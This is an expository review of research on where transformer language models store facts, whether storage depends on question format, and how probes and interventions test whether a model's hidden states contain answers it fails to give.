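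If one map works for many countries, it can't contain a separate entry for each of them, so the information that distinguishes Paris from Tokyo must already be in s. But earlier layers computed s, so we still have to ask where they got that information. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) linked such linear structure to how often facts occur in the training data. If rare facts are encoded less linearly, a linear reader may fail to recover them even when the weights store them.

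### Subjects as sums of attributes

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, worked out how a model could store facts in the subjects' vectors. Their toy task has N subjects and R relations. Each relation randomly assigns every subject a different attribute from a set of N attributes shared by all relations. Given a subject and a relation, the model has to output the attribute. Because the facts are random, the model has to memorise them and can't rely on a general rule.

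They prove that a one-layer transformer can solve this task with vectors of length

d = 6R log₂ N + 1

The vector for a subject is a sum of R codes, one for the subject's attribute under each relation, and each code occupies its own block of the vector. A small network then passes on the block for the queried relation and sets the others to zero.

A small example has two relations, "born in" and "lives in", and four countries with two-entry codes: Argentina (1, 1), Chile (1, −1), Mexico (−1, 1) and Peru (−1, −1). The proof uses longer codes but the same steps.

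| Input | Born-in block | Lives-in block | Relation number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, born in Argentina, lives in Mexico | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| Ben, born in Chile, lives in Argentina | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| "born in" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| "lives in" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |

For the question of where Ana lives, attention adds her vector to the one for "lives in", which gives (1, 1, −1, 1, 2). The selector then applies the following rule to every entry z of block m, where j is the relation number:

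new z = max(0, z − 2|m − j|) − max(0, −z − 2|m − j|)

In the second block, m and j are both 2, so the subtracted term is 0 and the entries stay at (−1, 1). In the first block, the subtracted term is 2, which is larger than any entry, so both entries become 0. Adding the blocks gives (−1, 1), the code for Mexico.

The selector contains no facts about Ana or Ben. If Ana moves to Peru, we only need to change her second block to (−1, −1), and the same selector gives the new answer. The facts are still in the model's weights, but they are in the table of token vectors rather than the feed-forward part.

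The short vectors save space in the layers that do the computing, which would otherwise have to store all NR facts themselves. The facts don't take up less space overall, because the table of N vectors needs about 6NR log₂ N numbers.

Questions that chain several relations, such as "Who is the mother of Ana's boss?", are harder to answer in a single pass. Ravfogel and colleagues give two constructions for chains of k relations. One needs a feed-forward part whose width grows with the number of facts, and the other needs vectors whose length grows with Rᵏ. They also prove a lower bound showing that some such growth is unavoidable. If the model writes out the intermediate name, it can look up that person's vector, and vectors of length on the order of R log N + k are enough.

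### What training finds

A proof that such a network exists doesn't show that training produces one. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained one-layer models on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 relations. As a control, they trained the same models with the input vectors fixed at random values, so the models had to store the facts in their other weights.

With learned vectors, a length of 128 was enough to memorise everything, even with 16 relations. The formula gives 1,153 for that case, so trained models use the space much more efficiently than the proof requires. With fixed vectors, the models needed a length of at least 512. The required length grew with the logarithm of N for learned vectors, but much faster for fixed ones.

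When the vectors were learned and long enough, a linear map for each relation recovered the attributes of held-out subjects almost perfectly. When the vectors were fixed, the same probe did no better than chance on the subject's vector, even though the larger of these models had also memorised every fact. A probe that fails at the subject's name may therefore show only that the model stores the fact elsewhere.

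The most direct test of the selector was a freeze-and-swap experiment:

1. Train the model, fit the linear maps that read each attribute from a subject's vector, then freeze the network.
2. Assign every subject new random attributes.
3. For each subject, calculate the shortest vector from which the fitted maps would read the new attributes, and put it in place of the old one.
4. Ask the frozen model about the new facts.

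If the feed-forward part stored the old facts, a model with that part replaced should answer at chance. But the frozen models reached what Ravfogel and colleagues call substantial accuracy without retraining, while accuracy in the control with fixed vectors was near chance. Neither probes nor geometry alone can give this kind of evidence, because it comes from replacing the proposed store and leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

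Models with too little space often answered with an attribute that the same subject had under another relation. In the example, the model would answer "Argentina" when asked where Ana lives. With 16 relations and vectors of length 48, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were of this type, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. A model with fixed vectors and similar accuracy made this type of error in only 39% of cases, so the pattern of errors might help to distinguish the two kinds of storage in real models. The paper doesn't report that anyone has tried this yet.

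### What carries over to pretrained models

For pretrained models, the evidence comes from a readout at every layer. Ravfogel and colleagues tested five models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 4,610 real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to turn the state at the subject's name into the output vector of the answer's first token. They tested the probe on other subjects and ranked all tokens in the vocabulary by how well they matched its output. The score is the average of 1/rank for the right token, so it is 1 if that token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

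For people, the score averaged over models was 0.44 on the input vectors and 0.69 at the best layer. For films, the best layer reached 0.44. On T-REx, a separate collection of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the right token ranked first in 53%–55% of cases, compared with 14%–18% for always giving the most common answer. The paper places the best layer at roughly 50%–80% of depth, but this is a loose description because its individual results range from 25% to 100%.

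| Claim | Proved for the toy task | Observed in trained one-layer models | Observed in pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short vector can hold all of a subject's facts | yes, with length 6R log₂ N + 1 | yes, with a shorter vector | no test |
| A linear reader can recover the facts at the subject | yes, by construction | almost perfectly | in part, best after several layers |
| A separate selector works with any facts | yes, by construction | supported by freeze-and-swap | no test |

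The readout also can't show which of the two accounts is right. If the feed-forward parts look up facts about Ponce and add them to the state at his name, as in the lookup account, the state contains a sum of attributes after a few layers. A linear probe can read those attributes whichever weights they came from. The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 suggests that early and middle layers add or rearrange information, as Geva's 2023 study found in older models.

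Pretrained models differ from the toy ones in this respect. Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model on sentences about their real entities. Probes predicted the right first token in 71% of cases from the input vectors, but in only 52% from the layer's output. A large model may well store some facts about a subject in its token vectors and many more in the layers above, particularly when the subject's name consists of several common tokens.

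### One fact, six kinds of question

Both accounts so far treat "the capital of France is Paris" as one item in one store, even if the store is spread over many weights. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested this assumption with six formats:

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is \_\_\_. |
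| Open question | What is the capital city of France? |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options |
| Negative multiple choice | What is NOT the capital city of France? (two options) |
| Verification | Is it true or false that the capital city of France is Paris? |

They followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, from early pretraining to the finished assistant. With a single store, a fact that the model can retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it has learned to handle:

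step when the fact appears in format t ≤ the later of (step when it first appears in another format, step when the model can handle t)

They count a model as able to handle a format once it reliably retrieves a quarter of the facts in that format. For example, the model could handle open questions after 85,000 training steps and multiple choice after 99,000. If it could name the capital of France in an open question by step 90,000, it should pick Paris from a list by step 99,000.

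The fact failed to appear on time in 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that could test this prediction. The failure rate was 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model. In formats other than verification, facts that the model could produce itself, as in an open question, appeared on time in 40%–90% of cases, depending on the pair of formats, compared with 3%–42% for facts it could only recognise, as in multiple choice.

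A single store could produce part of this pattern. A weakly stored fact may be enough for the model to pick Paris from four cities but not to produce it from the whole vocabulary. A quarter of the facts is also a low threshold for counting a format as learned. Elhelo and colleagues also tested whether the log-probability of an answer is the sum of one number for the fact and one for the format, as it should be with a simple single store. In the finished 7B model, 23% of the variation instead came from particular combinations of fact and format. But even a single store could fail this test if the formats turn the strength of a fact into a probability in different ways. The behavioural results therefore count against a simple single store, but they don't rule out more complicated ones.

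### Removing a fact from one format

The stronger evidence comes from the weights. For each pair of fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a *mask*, a list of attention heads and feed-forward neurons to switch off. They worked with four OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models, dropped the completion format and added questions that need two facts. Training rewarded masks that met four conditions:

- Switching the components off makes the model fail on the target pair.
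- Copying their activity from a normal run into a prompt without the subject's name restores the answer.
- Neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
- The mask contains as few components as possible.

They then tested the masks on wordings they hadn't used in training. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected components lowered accuracy on the target pair by 29%–89%, depending on the format, and changed accuracy on everything else by at most 8%. In Gemma-2-27B, the largest model, accuracy on the target pair fell by 10%–93%, and accuracy on everything else changed by at most 2%.

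These results conflict with the obvious version of a single store, in which each fact sits in one place and each format has its own machinery for reading it:

| Components switched off | Same fact, other formats | Other facts, same format |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store for the fact | should fail | should be unaffected |
| Reading machinery for the format | should be unaffected | should fail |
| Learned mask | nearly unaffected | nearly unaffected |

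So some components matter for one fact in one format and for little else. The masks for different formats also hardly overlapped, even when the researchers allowed overlap. On average, two masks for the same fact shared 5% of their combined neurons, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers, so a small shared core is possible.

However, the search would exclude a shared store even if one existed. Suppose early layers retrieve "Paris" for every format and pass it to later neurons that respond only to this fact in one format. Switching off the early layers would impair recall in all formats, and training penalises that, so the mask would contain only the later neurons. Copying the activity of those neurons would also restore the answer, since it already reflects what the early layers retrieved. Elhelo and colleagues reply that neurons of this kind themselves encode which fact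 they serve, so storage is specific to the format either way. This is a reasonable defence of their claim, but only an edit to the early layers would change the fact in every format.

They also found that models use components from several formats when they reason in writing before answering. When Gemma-2-9B was asked for the locations of landmarks, switching off a format's own components lowered accuracy by 20%–72% for direct answers, but only 12%–30% with reasoning. Switching off the most damaging components of another format lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers, but by 11%–31% with reasoning. The experiments used only well-known facts, which a model had to answer reliably in all formats, so the results may differ for less familiar facts.

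### What this means for a probe trained on one format

Most truth probes use true or false statements, which are closest to the verification format. If models store or retrieve facts partly by format, such a probe may detect information that the model can use to judge "The capital city of France is Paris" but not to answer "What is the capital city of France?". The reverse is also possible, so a probe's failure on statements doesn't show that the model would fail on the question. Format-dependent storage or retrieval would also fit Poulis and colleagues' finding that asking the model for a verdict changes the direction of a truth probe.

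Rewording the prompts is not enough to test for this. Rana's centroids carried over almost perfectly to other wordings, and ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases, but both tests used only prompts where the model has to supply the answer. A stricter test would train a probe on statements and apply it to states from open and multiple-choice questions about other subjects. It would then check whether an edit that changes the fact in one format also changes the probe's reading in the others.

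The probe's position also matters, because a state can only reflect the text up to its own position. If the subject's name opens the prompt, the state there is the same whatever question follows, so a probe at the name can't pick up anything specific to a format, unlike a probe at the end of the prompt. In Elhelo and colleagues' prompts, an instruction such as "Answer the following question" usually came before the name, so even the state at the name could differ between formats.

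## Do models know more than they say?

A model that accepts "The capital city of France is Paris" but fails to name the capital when asked has knowledge that doesn't always appear in its answers. Several papers make the stronger claim that a model's internal states can contain the right answer even when its output is wrong. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as output. A model that replies wrongly can still give the right answer a high probability, produce it in one of many sampled replies, or accept it when asked whether it is correct. The claim also depends on the probe used to read the states, because a trained probe may add knowledge that the model lacks.

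### Probing a model's own answers

Truth probes usually classify statements that researchers have written. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, instead trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. To get training data, they had four Llama 3 and Mistral models generate free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, then labelled each answer as correct or incorrect.

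The choice of token mattered. If a model replies "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the probe works best at the last token of "Hartford", not at the end of the reply. These are the AUROC values for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

| What predicts whether the answer is correct | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score of any token in the answer | 0.75 | 0.79 |
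| The model's own verdict when asked if the answer is true | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.83 |

In Llama, the best probe beats the best score from the output by only 0.04. On Winobias, a test of gender bias in how models interpret pronouns, the difference is much larger (0.93 against 0.63).

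The probe at the end of the question does fairly well even before the model has written anything. The probe may only be detecting whether the question is one the model can usually answer, for example because the subject is famous. That would be useful for predicting errors, but it wouldn't mean that the state contains the right answer when the model gets the question wrong.

Probes trained on one dataset rarely predicted errors on another better than the output scores did, unless the two datasets required similar skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of truth rather than a universal one.

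Their most direct evidence for unstated knowledge comes from sampling 30 answers to each question and using the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error, such as when the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The model's usual answer to such questions is wrong almost by definition, so there is a lot of room for improvement. Where the model was already mostly correct, the probe hardly helped.

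### Truth or familiarity?

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that such probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. It distinguishes two types of error. If a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is probably relying on a real association between the two names. If it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may have no information about her.

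To separate the two types, the researchers blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. In LLaMA-3-8B, about one error in six met this condition. They then trained separate detectors to distinguish each type of error from correct answers:

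| What the detector reads | AUROC, association-driven errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| State at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| State at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The method in the last row uses no information from the model, yet it comes close to the probes on the second type of error. Much of a probe's success on obscure subjects could therefore come from detecting that they are obscure. A subject's fame doesn't help identify association-driven errors, and the probes do much worse on them.

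The second column is somewhat less informative than it looks, because the researchers selected those errors for their weak dependence on the subject, and a probe can detect weak dependence. The first column doesn't have this problem, and a score of 0.69 there is clearly above chance, so the states may also contain some information about truth. The last-token probe read only the final layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues often got their best results from middle to later layers.

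The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong. After training on errors about unfamiliar subjects, the model declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of those that led to association-driven errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. When trained on association-driven errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to errors of that type.

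### Comparing answers to the same question

Familiarity with a subject can't explain why a probe prefers one answer to another when both are about the same subject. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore define knowledge by how well a score ranks the possible answers to one question:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

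K is 1 for a fact if every right answer, including alternative wordings, scores above every wrong one. An *external* score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an *internal* score can also use its hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?". The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

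| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Model's verdict that it is true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

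Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. But K ignores the size of the gaps, and "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". All the probe's scores are below 0.5, so it would reject all six answers if used as a yes-or-no classifier.

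Gekhman and colleagues applied this to about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, used another language model to mark them, and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe gave a higher average K than all three external scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and relation. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, which is the size of a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7. The average was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

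The best external score was always the model's judgment of whether a proposed answer was correct. In Llama, this score came much closer to the probe than the generation probabilities did. So part of the gap between the model's internal states and its replies is a gap between two kinds of output, judging answers and generating them. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but an experiment can only try a few. A better way of asking the model to judge answers might shrink the gap further.

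For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The researchers describe the model as knowing these answers perfectly but being unable to generate them. However, the probe could score an answer only after the researchers had supplied it and the model had read it. This shows that the right answer can be recognised from the model's internal states, which is a weaker ability than producing it.

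Using the probe to choose answers gave a small practical gain. The model's ordinary reply was correct for 21.2% of questions on average. Choosing the most probable of the sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples contained one would have given 44.3%, so the probe often failed to pick a correct answer that the model had produced. When the correct answer was added to samples that lacked it, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%.

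### What a probe can add

A probe is trained on labels, but it is usually compared with output scores that don't use them. Part of the probe's advantage may therefore come from the labels instead of the model.

| How the probe could gain an advantage | Control |
|---|---|
| It learns the tested facts from its training labels | Test it on other subjects and facts |
| It fits noise, or the best of many layers wins by luck | Shuffle the labels, and choose the layer on separate data |
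| It learns which answers are often right | Train a reader on the answers without the questions or the model |
| It learns the conventions of a test | Test it on another dataset, or give the model examples of the convention |

Gekhman and colleagues took particular care with the first problem. They kept knowledge of the test facts out of the training set and chose the probe's layer on a development set. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model had answered correctly. If the model doesn't know a fact, a probe can only fit the label by memorising it or finding some other cue. Training on known facts makes the probe more likely to learn how the model represents a correct answer.

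The third problem is harder to exclude this way. Suppose one record company released a tenth of the songs in a dataset and another released one in a thousand. A probe could learn to favor answers that name the first company, which would help with new songs too. Shuffling the probe's training labels would also destroy this shortcut, but a reader that sees only the answer's text would reveal it.

### Why some multiple-choice tests show a large gap

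Conventions matter most in multiple-choice tests. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a *knowledge probe* to predict the right option and compared its accuracy with the model's. They call the difference between what the probe reads and what the model answers the knowledge-prediction gap. The table shows how many percentage points the probe gained over the model:

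| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| MMLU, social sciences | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| MMLU, humanities | +2.6 | +3.4 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical research) | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| GSM8k (mathematical word problems) | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +21.3 | +19.6 |
| BBQ (social bias), age | +9.3 | +29.3 |
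| BBQ (social bias), religion | +0.7 | +10.6 |

Rana cites this work as showing a near-zero gap on MMLU and ARC. That is right for ARC and for two of the three MMLU groups, but not for the humanities group. That group includes formal logic, professional law and moral scenarios, so its gap may not come from remembered facts.

The probe and the model can disagree even when the probe's net gain is zero. On MMLU's science questions, they chose different options in about 10% of cases, but the probe lost about as many correct answers as it gained. On ARC they disagreed in only about 2% of cases, so there were few questions on which the probe could have found a correct answer that the model didn't give.

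The large gaps on the bias tests may arise because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples, from which they could learn how often "can't be determined" is the right answer. It is right for about half of the BBQ questions. Llama chose it in only 13%–27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38%–51%. Park and colleagues suggest instead that the model's tendency to give definite answers overrides its knowledge. To distinguish these explanations, one could include a few BBQ examples in the model's prompt and check how much of the gap remains.

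There is also some evidence against a purely test-specific convention. Probes from TruthfulQA raised agreement between the knowledge probe and the answers on BBQ's age questions by 5.7 percentage points, even though the two tests use different option symbols and numbers of options. But most other transfers had little effect, and the gain might reflect a preference for cautious answers, which could help on both tests.

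Park and colleagues then used the probes to correct the models' answers. A second probe, the *prediction probe*, predicts which option the model will choose. Their method, KAPPA, moves the hidden state along this probe's directions so that its scores match scaled-up scores from the knowledge probe. On TruthfulQA, Llama's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 73.5% when they did this in six layers, and Qwen's from 58.8% to 64.1%.

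These results show that the prediction probe's directions affect the answer. They provide less evidence about the knowledge probe's directions, which KAPPA uses only to calculate where to move the state. If the knowledge probe had learned from its labels to favour cautious options, KAPPA would pass that preference on to the model just as effectively. The improvement was also much smaller without answer options. Qwen's accuracy on open TruthfulQA questions rose from 41.7% to 44.2%.

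The two probes' directions were also further apart on tests with a larger gap. In Llama, the rank correlation across eight tests was 0.98. Some correlation is almost inevitable, since the two probes train on nearly the same labels when the model is usually right. On ARC, for example, the model chooses the right option in 85%–91% of cases.

### Near misses

A model can fail an open question but choose the right answer from a list. Rana calls a wrong answer to an open question a *near miss* if the model picks the right answer at least three times when shown the same four options in four different orders. Near misses made up 60% of wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B, 54% in Qwen2.5-7B and 52% in Gemma-2-9B, but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B, close to the 5% that independent guesses would produce.

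Rana then tested whether the state at the onset layer, where the answer becomes readable, already distinguishes near misses from real gaps in knowledge. For each wrong answer, Rana ranked the candidate answers' centroids (their average states) by distance from the model's state. The right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1–2 in near misses, depending on the model, and 4–8 in gaps.

| AUROC for near misses against gaps | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
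|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer's rank among the centroids | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Right answer's rank in the output | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model's confidence in its reply | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The first two measures do much better than confidence, but the comparison is unfair because they use the right answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer can use only confidence. The first two rows can be compared fairly, and there the state does no better than the output in three of the four models.

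This is evidence that when a model answers wrongly, it often ranks the right answer second or third. The output probabilities already contain about the same information, so this isn't evidence of hidden knowledge by Gekhman and colleagues' definition. The two results are hard to compare directly because Rana's questions have a short list of possible answers, while the answers in the other study include authors and spouses whom a model might never mention.

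### Readable, recoverable and generated

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) separate three questions that are easy to confuse when studying hidden knowledge: whether the answer can be read from earlier states, whether an intervention can make the model start with it, and whether the model then completes it correctly. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 factual questions each. The figures here are from a revised version, which corrects an error in how the first version read the final states.

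For the first question, they looked at cases where the model didn't rank the right answer's first token highest. They counted that token as readable if it outscored every decoy. The decoys were the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. With eight decoys, random ranking would succeed 1/9 of the time, or 11%.

| Reader | Failures in which the right token was readable |
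|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23%–42% |
| Tuned lens | 33%–43% |
| Trained probe | 27%–31% |
| The same probe trained on random labels | 10%–15% |
| All three real readers together | 10%–16% |

The trained probe beat the random-label control in every model, so its training procedure alone doesn't explain the result. But each reader failed on most of the errors, and the readers often disagreed about which answers were readable. A claim that a model encoded the right answer while giving a particular wrong one therefore depends heavily on which reader is used.

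To test whether the answers were recoverable, the researchers changed the final state h along the right token's output direction u, a vector of length 1:

new h = h + (T − h·u) u

T is the typical value of h·u when the model answers correctly. In the earlier two-token example, suppose the final state is (1, 3), so the model answers "Chile", and T is 4 for "Argentina". The new state is (4, 3), and the model now answers "Argentina".

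This edit put the right token first in 83%–92% of failures, while random changes of the same size did so in less than 1%. The edit writes the right token into the state whether or not the state already contained anything about it, so its success doesn't show that the model almost knew these answers. Readable answers were no easier to recover. When the researchers matched readable and unreadable failures by how far the right token was behind the top-ranked token, those readable with the logit lens recovered 7 to 16 percentage points less often than the unreadable ones.

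After the edit recovered the first token, the model continued from the edited state and got only 31%–38% of the full answers correct. Different names can share a first token, and the edit affects only the first step.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the model already has the missing information. For 18–45 questions per model, the researchers found one prompt format that produced the right answer and another that didn't. They then copied the state at the last position, three-quarters of the way through the network, from the successful prompt into the failing one. This recovered the first token of the right answer in 56%–89% of cases, compared with 0%–12% when the state came from a different question. Both prompts asked the same question, so the information evidently depended on the prompt format. But the experiment needs a prompt that already works, so it covers only facts that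 the model can sometimes state.

### Encoding and recall without access to the states

Researchers can look for unstated knowledge without a probe if the right prompt can draw out a fact. Calderon and colleagues did this by testing 13 models with Wikipedia passages and direct questions. They sampled eight responses to each question and counted the model as passing if more than half of the gradable responses were correct.

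Their two main definitions set different standards. A model *encodes* a fact if it passes either of the two tasks that include the passage, and *knows* it if it passes all four questions without the passage. They also repeat the four questions with *thinking*, which means that the model can write out intermediate reasoning first. This gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
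|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded nearly all the facts but failed to recall 25%–33% of them without thinking. They are no longer the newest models, so these results don't describe the current frontier. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers probably include in most training data, so the results provide little evidence about facts from rarer sources.

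The definitions alone can create much of such a gap. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task or question, independently of the others. It passes at least one of two tasks 99% of the time but all four questions only 66% of the time, a gap of 33 percentage points even though all are equally hard. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the definitions explain less of the real gap than this example suggests.

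Other comparisons depend less on this difference in standards. Models did worse on reversed questions, which give the object and ask for the subject, than on direct ones, but in multiple choice they recognised the right answers to both equally well. In the leading models, rare facts were a few percentage points less likely than popular ones to be encoded, but often more than 25 points less likely to be recalled. However, the gap in encoding can't be large when nearly all facts count as encoded.

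Thinking recovered 40%–65% of the facts that a model encoded but didn't know directly. The model could have retrieved each fact or inferred it from others, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. This distinction matters for the claim that the fact was stored all along, though not for most other purposes.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may elicit knowledge that seems available only in a model's states. Ruscio and Thompson's experiment with prompt formats fits this view, as does the finding that models can often verify answers they rarely generate.

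### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | Main alternative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A probe ranks right answers above wrong ones | The answer is decodable once someone proposes it | The probe learned the answer, or a shortcut to it, from its labels |
| The right answer's centroid is close to the state | The state favours that answer within a fixed set | The state only narrows the options, for example to one region |
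| The model completes a passage but fails a question | The fact is stored, and some contexts bring it out | The passage gives the answer away |

Suppose a model answers "Chile" when asked for Aníbal Ponce's country of citizenship. If a well-controlled probe scores "Argentina" above every other country, the model's weights probably contain something about his citizenship, though it could be only a weak association, such as one between his name and Buenos Aires. A hidden state close to Argentina's centroid supports a similar conclusion, but this method needs a list of countries and enough questions about each. If the model completes a biography of Ponce with "Argentina", the fact can't have come from a trained probe, but the completion doesn't show which states or layers contain it.

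None of these results shows that the model used the right answer when it produced the wrong one. Testing that would take an intervention.

Applying the probe and the behavioural test to the same facts would also help. This is feasible because Calderon and colleagues' 13 models included four Gemma 3 models, whose weights are public. If hidden knowledge depends mostly on context, the models should be able to complete passages about facts that they never generate in answer to a question but that a probe ranks perfectly. If they can't, either their states contain knowledge that these contexts don't bring out, or the probe has supplied some of it.
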